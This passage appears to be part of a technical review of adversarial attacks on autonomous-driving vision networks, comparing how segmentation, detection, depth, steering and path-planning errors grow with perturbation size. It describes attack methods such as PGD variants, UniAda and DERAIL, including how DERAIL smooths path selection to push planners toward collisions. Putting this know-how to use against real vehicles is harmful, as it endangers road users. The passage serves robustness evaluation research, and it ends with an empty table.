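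For a driving system, these explanations differ mainly in the remedy they imply. If non-robust features are the cause, a network that ignores them will lose some accuracy on ordinary roads. If superposition is the cause, a larger network might be both accurate and robust. If the scale of the gradients is the cause, regularisation should help. There is evidence for each explanation in some setting, and Stevinson and colleagues expect several causes to act together.

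### Where the linear estimate fails, and why error levels off

The first-order estimate is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples this one, so the estimate gets worse as ε grows, and it can be too high or too low.

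Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 levels. Across networks trained in different ways, the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even when the attacker used PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step. Networks trained against one-step attacks had about the same balance of accuracy and robustness as those trained against PGD. So the linear term dominates at one or two levels on small photographs. This is weaker evidence for a street scene at eight levels, because the estimate would hold there only if the linear pieces of the network were much larger.

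The gradient can be close to zero at the original image, as it was in the extremely confident classifiers that Croce and Hein examined. The gradient-based estimate of the error is then also close to zero, even though a larger step could cause a large error.

The linear estimate also ignores limits on the output. The steering network that Wu and colleagues attacked can only output values between −1 and 1. If it returns 0.1 on the clean picture, no perturbation can move the output by more than 1.1, but a linear estimate can predict a change of 5 or 50 when ε is large. The error curve follows the straight line while ε is small, then levels off as the output nears its limit.

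Success rates level off as the budget ε grows because fewer pictures are left to fail. In the linear model of Godfrey and colleagues, an attack on a picture succeeds if ε is at least the picture's distance from the decision boundary, so the success rate at a given ε is the share of pictures within that distance. The rate rises steeply where many pictures lie at similar distances. If an attack already succeeds on 90% of pictures at two levels, doubling the budget can add at most ten percentage points. The same reasoning applies to the pixels in a segmentation map, each of which changes its label at its own budget.

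Estimated distance has no natural ceiling as low as these, but its error can also level off. As the perturbation grows, ReLUs switch on and off and the gradient changes direction, so a colour value that has already moved by the full ε in one direction may increase the error more if moved in the other. Colour values also cannot leave their valid range, so a value of 3 in a night scene can fall by only three levels, however large ε is.

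A plateau can also come from a failed search, in which case a stronger attack at the same budgets may raise the error.

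## Perturbation size and error in segmentation, detection and depth estimation

An error curve shows the budget at which error starts to rise, how steeply it rises, and where it levels off. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) published early curves of this kind for street scenes in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked six segmentation networks at budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels, using Cityscapes, a dataset of pictures from car-mounted cameras in which almost every pixel is labelled with one of 19 classes.

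The most accurate of the six, PSPNet, had a mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) of 74.4% on unaltered images. Under the one-step gradient-sign method, this fell to 58.5% at a quarter of a level, 48.9% at one level, 46.0% at two, 16.0% at eight and 1.9% at 32. The smallest budget already lowered the score by 16 points, so the error must start to rise below a quarter of a level. The rise is steepest there, at about 64 points per level, compared with five points per level between four and eight. A plot that spaces the budgets 1, 2, 4 and 8 evenly makes the rise look steeper between four and eight than at the start. Beyond 16 levels, the score is so low that it can barely fall further.

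There are two ways to take a single number from such a curve, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains. One is to fix the budget and find the worst score within it,

h_ε(x, y) = min h(f(x + δ), y) over every δ whose size is at most ε,

where h is a score such as pixel accuracy. The other is to fix a drop in the score and find the smallest budget that can cause it. PSPNet's score under the one-step attack, for example, halves at just under four levels. Nobody can compute either number exactly for a large network, and an attack gives only a bound on each.

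### Why the tasks respond differently

A segmentation network scores every class at each pixel and assigns the one with the highest score. Let m be the margin, the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The label is correct as long as m is positive, so a perturbation that halves m leaves the label unchanged, while one slightly more than twice as large flips it. To first order, flipping one pixel's label takes a perturbation budget of m/‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of m with respect to the colour values.

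The attacker must use one perturbation for the whole picture, and a colour change that lowers one pixel's margin may raise another's. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that an attack on every label in a full-size Cityscapes picture, which has 2048×1024 pixels, has to meet about two million conditions at once. Each label flips abruptly, but different labels flip at different budgets, so the average error over a dataset rises smoothly with the budget.

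mIoU usually falls faster than pixel accuracy because a mislabelled pixel counts against two classes, the one it belongs to and the one it was assigned to. If a perfectly segmented class loses half its pixels and gains the same number of false ones, its intersection-over-union drops from 1 to 1/3.

An object detector also has a threshold. It gives each candidate box a confidence score, and the driving system ignores boxes that score below some minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, a nearby car with a score of 0.9 is still detected after a drop of 0.3, while a half-hidden cyclist with a score of 0.55 is ignored after a drop of 0.06.

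Estimated distance has no such threshold. To first order, it shifts by ε‖g‖₁, where g is now the gradient of the distance, so the error grows from zero in proportion to the budget. A threshold applies later, when a planner decides whether the car ahead is close enough to brake for.

### Street scenes under stronger attacks

Arnab and colleagues also ran an iterative version of the gradient-sign method, which changes each value by one level per step. For a budget of ε levels, the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, rounded up. This gives one step at a quarter or half a level, two steps at one level and 36 at 32 levels, so the number of steps varies widely along a single curve. At the two smallest budgets, the iterative attack is the same as the one-step attack and gives identical scores. At two levels, it lowers PSPNet's score to 25.4%, compared with 46.0% for the one-step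 attack. The one-step curve is therefore nearly flat between one and two levels because the attack is weak, rather than because PSPNet is robust.

At 16 and 32 levels, the one-step attack did more damage than the iterative one, so the iterative attack must have missed more damaging perturbations within the same size limit. Arnab and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that a property of the dataset caused it. At 32 levels, the one-step attack left PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean score on Cityscapes but 27.9% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday internet photographs. Curves of error against perturbation size from such photographs may therefore be a poor guide to error on street scenes.

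Rony and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that makes a network mislabel at least 99% of a picture's labelled pixels. Their attack, ALMA prox, takes 500 steps and gives every pixel its own penalty weight, which rises while the network still labels that pixel correctly. The median size on Cityscapes was 0.24 of a level for DeepLabV3+, a standard segmentation network, and 0.33 for SegFormer, a more recent transformer network. No picture needed more than 0.55 of a level with DeepLabV3+, and the mIoU at that size was 2.1%. Rony and colleagues contrast this with the 2017 study, which reported scores of around 50% at a full level and, they say, greatly overestimated robustness.

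Resolution explains part of the gap. Arnab and colleagues shrank the images to 1024×512, while Rony and colleagues attacked them at full size, with four times as many colour values. If the √n rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues holds for these networks, the same budget does about twice as much damage at full size. But the gap is more than twofold. The iterative attack of 2017 needed about 1.2 levels just to halve PSPNet's score, while ALMA prox destroyed almost the whole segmentation with a fifth of that.

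*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent curves of error against perturbation size. It compares six attacks on PSPNet, all with 300 steps and the same step-size rule at every perturbation size, so that only the loss function differs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) tests only eight sizes, but runs ten attacks on each image and keeps the most damaging result.

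The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes in per cent and perturbation budgets in levels out of 255. None of these networks was trained to resist attacks.

| Budget | Arnab and colleagues: PSPNet, one step | Arnab and colleagues: PSPNet, iterative, 1–36 steps | Arnab and colleagues: ENet, iterative, 1–36 steps | Matyasko and colleagues: PSPNet, cross-entropy, 300 steps | Matyasko and colleagues: PSPNet, masked cross-entropy, 300 steps | Halmosi and colleagues: PSPNet, worst of ten attacks |
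|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 74.4 | 74.4 | 53.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 39.6 | 12.9 | 5.0 | – |
| 0.5 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 35.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 2 | 46.0 | 25.4 | 14.2 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 36.3 | 16.4 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| 8 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 5.7 | – | – | 0.0 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | – | – | – |
| 32 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 2.7 | – | – | – |

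With perturbations of a quarter of a level, PSPNet kept 79% of its clean score under the 2017 attack, but only 19% under the 2026 attack with ordinary cross-entropy and 7% with the masked version. The 2017 attack also used cross-entropy, so most of the difference between 79% and 19% probably comes from the 2026 attack taking 300 steps instead of one. The comparison isn't exact, because the two PSPNets have different clean scores and Matyasko and colleagues tested only the centre of each picture.

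### Half a level and less

Rounding pixel values to 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a level. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor any they compared it with produces a valid 8-bit image. Their results, and the two smallest budgets in the table, therefore apply to fractional pixel values fed directly to the network, not to files a camera could have saved.

Fractional pixel values can still arise in a driving system that shrinks the camera's picture. If the software averages each block of two by two pixels, changing one of the four by one level changes the average by a quarter of a level. An attacker could then use whole-level changes to produce many fractional ones, if the software doesn't round the averages. The score of zero at a limit of one level also suggests that whole-level changes would be enough, since attacks that use gradient signs tend to change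 most values by the full amount allowed.

Rounding also gives a rough baseline for random noise. In every picture in an 8-bit dataset, it has changed each colour value by up to half a level, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.29. PSPNet scores 68.6% on such pictures without an attack, so it evidently works despite random changes of this size. A change of a quarter of a level, chosen to mislead the network, reduces its score to 5%.

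### How the loss function changes the curve

The usual training loss for segmentation is cross-entropy, −log p averaged over the pixels, where p is the probability that the network gives a pixel's true class. An attack that maximises this loss wastes much of its effort on pixels that are already misclassified, because the loss has no upper limit and a few very wrong pixels can dominate the average. Suppose one pixel is already wrong, with p = 0.001, and another is correct, with p = 0.9. Lowering the first pixel's p to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to the total loss, but the pixel was already wrong. Lowering the second's to 0.4 adds only 0.8, although it changes the predicted label if a single other class has the remaining 0.6.

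Masked cross-entropy leaves out pixels that are already misclassified. Two other attacks in the comparison, SegPGD and CosPGD, change the weight of each pixel instead. SegPGD begins with the correctly labelled pixels and gradually includes the others. CosPGD gives more weight to pixels where the network's output still matches the original.

Matyasko and colleagues replace −log p with the Tsallis cross-entropy,

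L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

which multiplies the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy by p^(1−q). With q = −2 the multiplier is p³, or 0.73 for the pixel at 0.9 and one billionth for the pixel at 0.001. A bound on the gradient peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and moves towards zero as q approaches 1, where the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The attack raises q from −2 to 1 as it runs, so it starts with pixels that the network labels confidently and correctly, and then moves to less certain ones.

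This attack had the best average rank over 21 combinations of dataset, network and budget. On the ordinary PSPNet in the table, however, masked cross-entropy did slightly better at a quarter of a level, reducing pixel accuracy to 6.5% compared with 7.2%. Matyasko and colleagues also tried fixed values of q and kept the worst result for each picture. This combination beat each value used alone in every setting they tested, so an attack with even a well-chosen loss function misses some damaging perturbations.

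The choice of the attack's loss function matters more for networks that are harder to attack. For a PSPNet trained on perturbed images, attacks at one perturbation level reduced pixel accuracy to 16.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and 2.7% with masked cross-entropy. Testing only with ordinary cross-entropy would therefore make the network seem about six times as accurate under attack as it is.

The number of steps also matters more near the start of the curve, where the few damaging perturbations are much harder to find. *SegPGD* (2022) presents its attack as a way to match ordinary PGD in fewer steps. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) tests attacks with 3 to 50 steps at eight levels on PASCAL VOC, and its own method brings the mIoU below 3% by the tenth step. Ten steps are plenty when the perturbation budget is many times larger than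 necessary.

### Weak attacks and false rankings

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that published claims of robust segmentation depended on weak attacks. They re-tested networks trained on perturbed images, using a perturbation size of eight levels throughout. One of these, a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT, had a mIoU of 49.6% on clean Cityscapes images, calculated for each image and then averaged. DAG, an older attack, repeatedly adds the gradient from the pixels that the network still classifies correctly. With a small step size, it only lowered the score to 45.3%, so the network seemed almost immune. Tripling the step size lowered the score to 20.8%, and the worst result of ten attacks was 0.02%.

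A weak attack can also rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. With small steps, DAG left two other DeepLabv3 networks at 33.5% and 32.8%, so DDC-AT appeared to be the best defence of the three. Under all ten attacks, the other two scored 15.9% and 21.8%, while DDC-AT scored almost zero. The same thing happened in the 2017 study, where the one-step curves of PSPNet and an older network, FCN8, cross at a perturbation of about eight levels. At 16 levels, FCN8 scores 7.7% and PSPNet 2.8%. Under the iterative attack, PSPNet stays ahead at every perturbation size.

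This is a problem for large benchmarks, which have to use attacks that need little compute. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors, with 20 attack steps for each test. It uses only general-purpose attacks on the detectors, on the grounds that relative performance matters more than absolute scores. Halmosi and colleagues' results cast doubt on that reasoning, because different networks were vulnerable to different attacks and no single attack was always the strongest.

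In the segmentation half of the benchmark, by contrast, almost all of the networks fail completely at eight levels, so their scores are too close to zero to rank them or to relate robustness to design. A useful comparison of ordinary networks needs budgets below one level, where the 2026 curves drop. Eight levels became the customary budget in segmentation research, including in *SegPGD* and the work of Halmosi and colleagues, but it is far into the flat part of the curve for any network without special training.

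Results are especially suspect when accuracy under attack levels off at a high value. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), SegFormer networks trained on images with altered textures drop to about 80% of their clean Cityscapes accuracy under attack, then barely change as the perturbation budget grows. This training might make a network somewhat harder to attack. But Rony and colleagues made an ordinary SegFormer mislabel 99% of pixels with a perturbation of a third of a level, so accuracy may have levelled off because the attack failed to find more damaging perturbations.

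Rony and colleagues report an extreme case of a stalled search. They ran PGD with cross-entropy for 40 steps at each of 13 trial budgets and allowed budgets of up to 255 levels, enough to replace the picture entirely. For more than half of the Cityscapes pictures, the attack still did not make DeepLabV3+ mislabel 99% of the pixels. ALMA prox makes the same networks fail with a perturbation of a quarter of a level, so PGD's failure came from its search.

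### Different goals and different scores

The same PGD attack worked far better when Rony and colleagues targeted specific wrong labels, with a median perturbation size of 3.5 levels. The cross-entropy loss probably explains the difference. A targeted attack minimises −log p for the target label, which approaches zero once a pixel has that label. Those pixels then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the attack focuses on the rest.

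A strong attack usually needs a larger perturbation to produce a chosen segmentation than to cause arbitrary errors. On Cityscapes, Rony and colleagues tried to make the network output the same plausible street layout for every picture, built from the most common label at each position in the training set. Compared with causing arbitrary errors, this raised the median perturbation size from 0.24 to 1.15 levels for DeepLabV3+ and from 0.33 to 0.65 for SegFormer. On PASCAL VOC, the target was a picture with no objects, which needed a slightly smaller perturbation than arbitrary errors did because most pixels there are background anyway. The targeted attack on Cityscapes is also the more dangerous one, since a later check could easily reject a segmentation in which nearly every label is absurd.

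*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) presents perturbations that are each designed to work on all images. One changes each pixel value by at most ten levels and makes the network output the same street scene for every image. Another removes every pedestrian from the output and leaves the other labels unchanged.

The usual scores barely change when an attack achieves the second goal. Suppose the network segments pedestrians with an intersection-over-union (IoU) of 60% and an attack reduces this to zero without affecting the other 18 classes. The mean IoU over all 19 classes (mIoU) falls by 60/19, or about three points. If pedestrians fill 1% of the picture, pixel accuracy falls by at most one point. An untargeted attack that lowered mIoU by three points would look harmless on an error curve.

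Small objects cause a similar problem. The standard mIoU adds up the pixels of each class over the whole dataset before dividing. If a network perfectly segments a car of 90,000 pixels in one picture and misses a car of 1,000 pixels in another, the pooled score for cars is 98.9%. Scoring each picture separately and averaging the results gives 50%. Halmosi and colleagues found a similar gap in a network trained on perturbed PASCAL VOC pictures. Under a perturbation of eight levels, its pooled mIoU was 32.8% but its average over pictures was only 13.2%, because the attacks had erased small objects and left large ones. The networks they tested on Cityscapes didn't show this gap, so it doesn't always occur. But a distant pedestrian is a small object, and a pooled score could hide a network's failure to segment one.

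Resolution affects the number of colour values, and it also affects whether a perturbation works. Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations for the network Deeplab v2 on PASCAL VOC at one image size and tested them at another, with a limit of eight levels. A perturbation made for the full-size image cut the full-size network to 15.5% of its clean score, while one made for the half-size image left it at 100%. A perturbation computed for the wrong stage of a camera pipeline could therefore appear harmless, and the resulting error curve would be a poor measure of the network's robustness.

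### Object detection

Average precision, the standard score for detectors, depends on how a detector ranks its boxes rather than on the scores themselves, so it can stay the same even when a car would miss more objects. If a perturbation lowered every score by 0.3 and the detector still reported all the boxes, the ranking and the average precision would not change. But a driving system that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would lose every object that had scored below 0.8.

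Errors in a box's position also count only past a threshold. A box that shifts sideways by a fraction s of its width has an intersection-over-union of (1 − s)/(1 + s) with the original. At the usual minimum of 0.5, a box shifted by just under a third of its width still counts as a correct detection, but a slightly larger shift produces both a missed object and a false detection.

Chen and colleagues report that under the one-step attack, the YOLOv8 stop-sign detector had 90% precision (the share of detections that are correct) and 61% recall (the share of signs that are detected). Most errors were therefore missed signs rather than false detections, as expected if the attack lowers confidence scores below the detection threshold.

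Their random-noise comparison is more puzzling, because optimised changes should do far more harm than noise of the same size. Gaussian noise reduced the detector's average precision to 70%, slightly lower than the 73% under the one-step attack. But Chen and colleagues define the noise by its variance and the attack by its largest change, so the two may not be equally large. Unless the sizes match, the result doesn't show that the detector is as sensitive to noise as to an attack. Still, recall under the unoptimised noise was 63%, so the detector missed more than a third of the signs.

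*SemSegBench & DetecBench* ranks its 61 detectors mainly on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Detectors that do better on clean pictures also tend to do better under attack, but the correlation is weak. A few, including DINO and RTMDet, stand out both on clean pictures and under attack, but only in versions with a large backbone (the part that extracts features). The ranking uses only two general-purpose attacks, so these detectors may be more robust, or the attacks may just be failing to find perturbations that would fool them.

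Driving systems increasingly use detectors that combine images from several cameras into one bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings. In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) attacked several of these models, including the camera-only BEVDet. They adapted PGD, Auto-PGD and other attacks to BEVDet, and also tried patches, which change only the pixels inside a rectangle over the object. They conclude that both camera-only models and models that add lidar (laser distance measurement) are vulnerable, and that attacks can transfer between them. The patch results don't belong on the same curve of error against perturbation size as whole-image perturbations, because a patch can change a pixel by any amount, even from black to white.

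In this kind of detector, errors in estimated distance can count as detection errors. Xie and colleagues count a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, measured along the ground. With a two-metre limit, for example, an attack that gradually pushes a car's estimated position away from the camera does not affect the score until the error reaches two metres, and then the car counts as missed.

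With six cameras, an attacker can also change about six times as many colour values as with one. By the √n rule, this could increase the worst-case effect by a factor of about 2.4 for an output that depends on all six images. The increase for any one object should be much smaller, since a car usually appears in only one or two of the images.

### Distance, stereo and optical flow

Chen and colleagues also measured how much attacks shift the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead in openpilot's network, Supercombo. They altered only the part of the picture that contains that vehicle. The table gives the average shift, in metres, from the estimate on the clean picture. CAP-Attack updates its perturbation from frame to frame as the car drives.

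| Attack | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One-step gradient sign | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |

The columns are distance ranges, not perturbation budgets, so they don't show how error changes with perturbation size, but the results do show the effect of attack strength. Auto-PGD shifts the predicted distance, a continuous output, about twice as far as the one-step attack in every range. In segmentation, a better search can have a larger effect, and a system that still works under a weak attack can be useless under a stronger one.

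An average shift of 34 metres for a vehicle less than 20 metres away must be mostly outwards, since an estimated distance can't fall below zero. The network therefore greatly overestimates the distance to a nearby vehicle, which could make a driving system brake too late. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger errors at close range to nearby vehicles filling more of the image. That is plausible for the first two columns, since a vehicle at 10 metres covers about nine times as many pixels as one at 30, and the error is about four times as large. But a vehicle at 70 metres covers less than a fifth of the area of one at 30, and the error is the same, so area can't be the whole explanation. The network's estimate may depend more on each pixel when the vehicle is distant.

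The noise figures probably understate the effect of noise. Noise should push the estimate outwards about as often as inwards, so most of the errors cancel in these averages. Averaging the absolute errors would give a fairer comparison.

Stereo systems calculate distance from two cameras side by side. A network finds each object's disparity d, the number of pixels by which its position differs between the two pictures, and the distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. A small disparity error Δd therefore changes the distance by about

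ΔZ ≈ Z²Δd/(fB).

Suppose a stereo pair has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its cameras are half a metre apart. If an attack lowers the disparity by one pixel, an object at 10 metres appears at 10.2, but one at 50 metres appears at 55.6. The depth error is about 27 times as large at the longer distance, the reverse of the pattern in Supercombo. The same attack can therefore look very different depending on whether its error is plotted in pixels of disparity or in metres.

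Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. Its error is usually measured as endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the estimated and true end of that movement. Like disparity, endpoint error has no threshold, so a perturbation of any size can shift it slightly. An attacker may change one frame or both, and applying the same budget to each of two frames allows twice as many changes as applying it to one. Flow and stereo curves are comparable only if the number of altered images and the unit of error match.

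## Perturbation size and error in steering, planned paths and driving

A steering angle, like an estimated distance, varies continuously, so even a tiny perturbation can shift it slightly. For safety, it matters whether the shift is a fraction of a degree or large enough to take the car out of its lane.

In an early experiment, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, 2019) used pictures from a driving competition run by the online school Udacity to test networks trained to choose between left, straight and right. For each test picture, they searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network choose a specific wrong direction. On a network called Epoch, all 600 attempts succeeded with changes of L2 size 0.82 or less.

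Epoch takes 128×128-pixel images as input, which have 49,152 colour values each. Dividing 0.82 by √49,152 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.0037 per value, or just under one level.

Their other network, based on an NVIDIA design, needed a perturbation with an L2 size of 121. On the same scale, this is a root-mean-square change of 139 levels, which would badly distort the picture. Yet Chernikova and colleagues describe the altered pictures as very similar to the originals, only darker. They suggest that the network is more robust because it is more complex. Alternatively, the figure of 121 may be based on colour values from 0 to 255, in which case the change was only about half a level.

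A separate attack on a version of Epoch that returns an angle raised the squared error by a median factor of 2.4 across 100 pictures, and by a factor of 69 in the worst case. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, apparently in units where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so no error exceeded about 3 degrees. The picture with the 69-fold rise must have started with an error of less than half a degree. In ordinary tests without an attack, the network's mean squared error was 0.03, equivalent to a typical error of over 4 degrees. The attack therefore made some unusually accurate predictions worse, but no worse than the network's usual ones.

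### Larger steering errors at two levels

UniAda, first published in a journal in 2024, caused much larger errors. In one example, Zhang and colleagues moved a predicted steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees with a perturbation budget of two levels. They computed one perturbation for each of 14 short driving videos, aiming to make the car turn right and accelerate in every frame. They compared UniAda with attacks that compute a new perturbation for each frame, and with a version that targeted only steering.

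The table gives the average steering error in degrees. CILRS and CILR are networks trained in a simulator, while MotionTransformer processes real video.

| Attack | CILRS, ε = 2/255 | CILR, ε = 2/255 | MotionTransformer, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign, new for each frame | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Perturbation Attack, new for each frame | 16.6 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| UniAda's method, steering only | 23.7 | – | 3.3 |
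| UniAda, steering and acceleration | 29.2 | 25.6 | 3.5 |

At the same budget, the steering error of CILRS ranges from 1 to 29 degrees, depending on the attack. The worst case is probably well above 29 degrees. UniAda uses the same perturbation for every frame and targets acceleration as well as steering. An attack that can choose a new perturbation for each frame should do at least as much damage, because it could always choose the shared one. An attack that targets only steering should also cause at least as much steering error. Both kinds of attack did less damage than UniAda, so their searches must have missed more damaging perturbations.

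The error was smaller on real video despite the larger budget, but this doesn't show that real video is safer. MotionTransformer also receives optical flow, which the attack left unchanged, and its design and training data differ from those of the other two networks. Its steering error also varied widely around the average, staying below 3.5 degrees in two thirds of frames but exceeding 28 degrees in about 5%.

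Zhang and colleagues call these perturbations universal, but in a narrow sense. They tested each one on the same frames they had used to compute it, and each video had 15 to 66 frames. A perturbation computed for CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, although the two designs are closely related.

### Shifting a planned path

Many newer systems output a path instead of a steering angle. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked two of them, TransFuser and SimLingo, in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. TransFuser combines camera images with lidar, and the attack altered only the images. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, in which an image network feeds a language model that produces driving actions.

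The attack compresses the picture into a short numerical code, alters both the code and the process that decodes it, and then decodes the result, rather than adding a bounded change to each pixel. It is meant to disturb the features in the system's image-processing layers, especially in the lower part of the picture, where the road usually is. The attacker needs gradients from those layers, but not from the layers that plan the path.

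The table compares it with PGD. Path shift is the average distance between the paths planned from the clean and altered pictures. An attack succeeds if it causes a collision, takes the car off the road or moves it too far out of its lane. SSIM and LPIPS estimate how similar two pictures look. A higher SSIM or lower LPIPS means a closer match.

| System and scenes | Attack | Path shift (m) | Success rate (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
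|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, busy junctions | PGD | 5.79 | 85.0 | 0.722 | 0.372 |
| TransFuser, busy junctions | Flow matching | 3.71 | 69.4 | 0.876 | 0.147 |
| TransFuser, highway | PGD | 6.00 | 92.0 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| TransFuser, highway | Flow matching | 4.93 | 88.2 | 0.881 | 0.141 |
| SimLingo, daytime | PGD | 6.79 | 95.5 | 0.795 | 0.346 |
| SimLingo, daytime | Flow matching | 3.36 | 87.1 | 0.961 | 0.074 |

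Flow matching changed the images less by both measures, but it also shifted the paths less. On SimLingo, it halved the path shift but lowered the success rate by only eight points. A success rate depends on whether each result passes a threshold, and a shift of three metres is often enough to leave a lane.

Zeng and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that flow matching balances damage and similarity better than PGD, because they report PGD at only one strength and don't give its pixel budget. With a smaller budget, PGD would have changed the pictures less and might still have shifted the paths by three or four metres. A fair comparison would run PGD at several budgets and measure the path shifts of both methods at equal SSIM or LPIPS.

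They also tested whether images made to fool one system would fool the other. Those made for SimLingo had little effect on TransFuser, where flow matching shifted the path by 0.5 metres and succeeded 13% of the time. Those made for TransFuser shifted SimLingo's path by 1.2 to 1.3 metres and succeeded 45% to 51% of the time across all six attacks. Similar results from such different methods suggest that SimLingo may react to almost any disturbance of this kind. They didn't test this with random noise of a matching size.

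### Switching to an unsafe path

Some planners choose a path from a fixed list instead of calculating one freely. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these in *Off the Rails*. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 candidate paths and refines them before scoring. The other three are versions of GTRS, with lists of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 paths. In all four, neural networks score the candidates using features from the camera images, and the planner returns the path with the highest score. No later step checks whether that path hits a car or leaves the road.

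A small change in the scores can therefore change the path completely. Suppose braking behind a lorry scores 7.2 and swerving around it scores 7.0. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05 does not change the planned path. A perturbation slightly more than twice as strong makes the car swerve.

Switching from the chosen path to an unsafe one requires, to first order, a perturbation budget of m/‖g‖₁, where m is the gap between the two paths' scores and g is the gradient of that gap. The formula has the same form as the one for changing a pixel's label in segmentation.

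Bouzidi and colleagues also give a theorem about this gap, m. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast one quantity can change as another changes. Let A be the limit for the image features as the pixels change, and B the limit for each score as the features change. A perturbation with budget ε can then change each score by at most ABε, so it can close a gap of at most 2ABε. This proves that a budget below m/(2AB) can't switch the path. They conclude that a budget above m/(2AB) is sufficient to switch it, but the inequality doesn't prove that, so the evidence that these planners are fragile has to come from the experiments.

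Choosing the highest score also leaves an attack without a useful gradient, since a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the choice. The attack in *Off the Rails*, called DERAIL, gets around this by replacing the chosen path with a weighted average of all the candidates,

τ̂ = Σᵥ softmax(βℓ)ᵥ τᵥ,

where τᵥ is candidate v and ℓ is the list of scores. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring candidates. This average changes smoothly with the picture, so PGD can push it forwards, sideways or towards abrupt braking. DERAIL needs no correct path for comparison. Its makers judge success by the path that the unmodified planner then chooses.

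The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision. Each attack altered only the front camera's image, by up to eight levels.

| Planner | Candidate paths | No attack | PGD on the training loss | Attack on image features | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3 | 29.8 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5 | 30.7 | 11.2 | 45.0 |
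| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 25.8 |

GTRS-Dense would have seemed immune if tested only with ordinary PGD. The attack on image features maximized the change in the image encoder's output, but DiffusionDrive had hardly any more collisions. Evidently, badly disturbed features need not lead to a bad path, and an attack that ignores the path can miss the perturbations that do.

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a longer list of candidate paths makes a planner more vulnerable, because more unsafe paths score almost as well as the safe one. But in their results, GTRS-Dense, which has the longest list, had the fewest collisions under DERAIL. The planners differ in other ways too, so list length could still have an effect.

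DERAIL also does not find the worst-case perturbations. For GTRS-DP, one perturbation shared by all frames lowered the overall planning score by 75.6%, compared with 73.8% for a separate perturbation in each frame. The separate searches must therefore have missed more damaging perturbations, as with UniAda. DERAIL's three goals also conflict. In a smaller test, removing the braking goal raised the collision rate from 66% to 71% for GTRS-DP and from 49% to 57% for GTRS-Dense.

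Attacks on the front camera did more harm than attacks on either side camera. For GTRS-Aug, the front-camera attack lowered the planning score by 65%, and each side-camera attack lowered it by about 12%. The front view shows the road ahead, but it also fills about half of the network's input, while each side view fills about a quarter. The software makes this input by cropping the three pictures, joining them and shrinking the result to 1024×256 pixels. The gap in scores is larger than the twofold difference in area would suggest, so the content of the front view probably matters too.

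The collision rates come from NAVSIM, which simulates a car following a path planned from a single moment's camera images. The planner receives no new images as the car moves, so it can't correct a mistake. The test therefore lacks the feedback of a closed loop, although Bouzidi and colleagues call it a closed-loop evaluation.

### How planning errors grow with the budget

The same work includes an error curve for GTRS-Aug. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each fault after 20 attack steps.

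| Budget | Collision | Off the road | Wrong way | Too close to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
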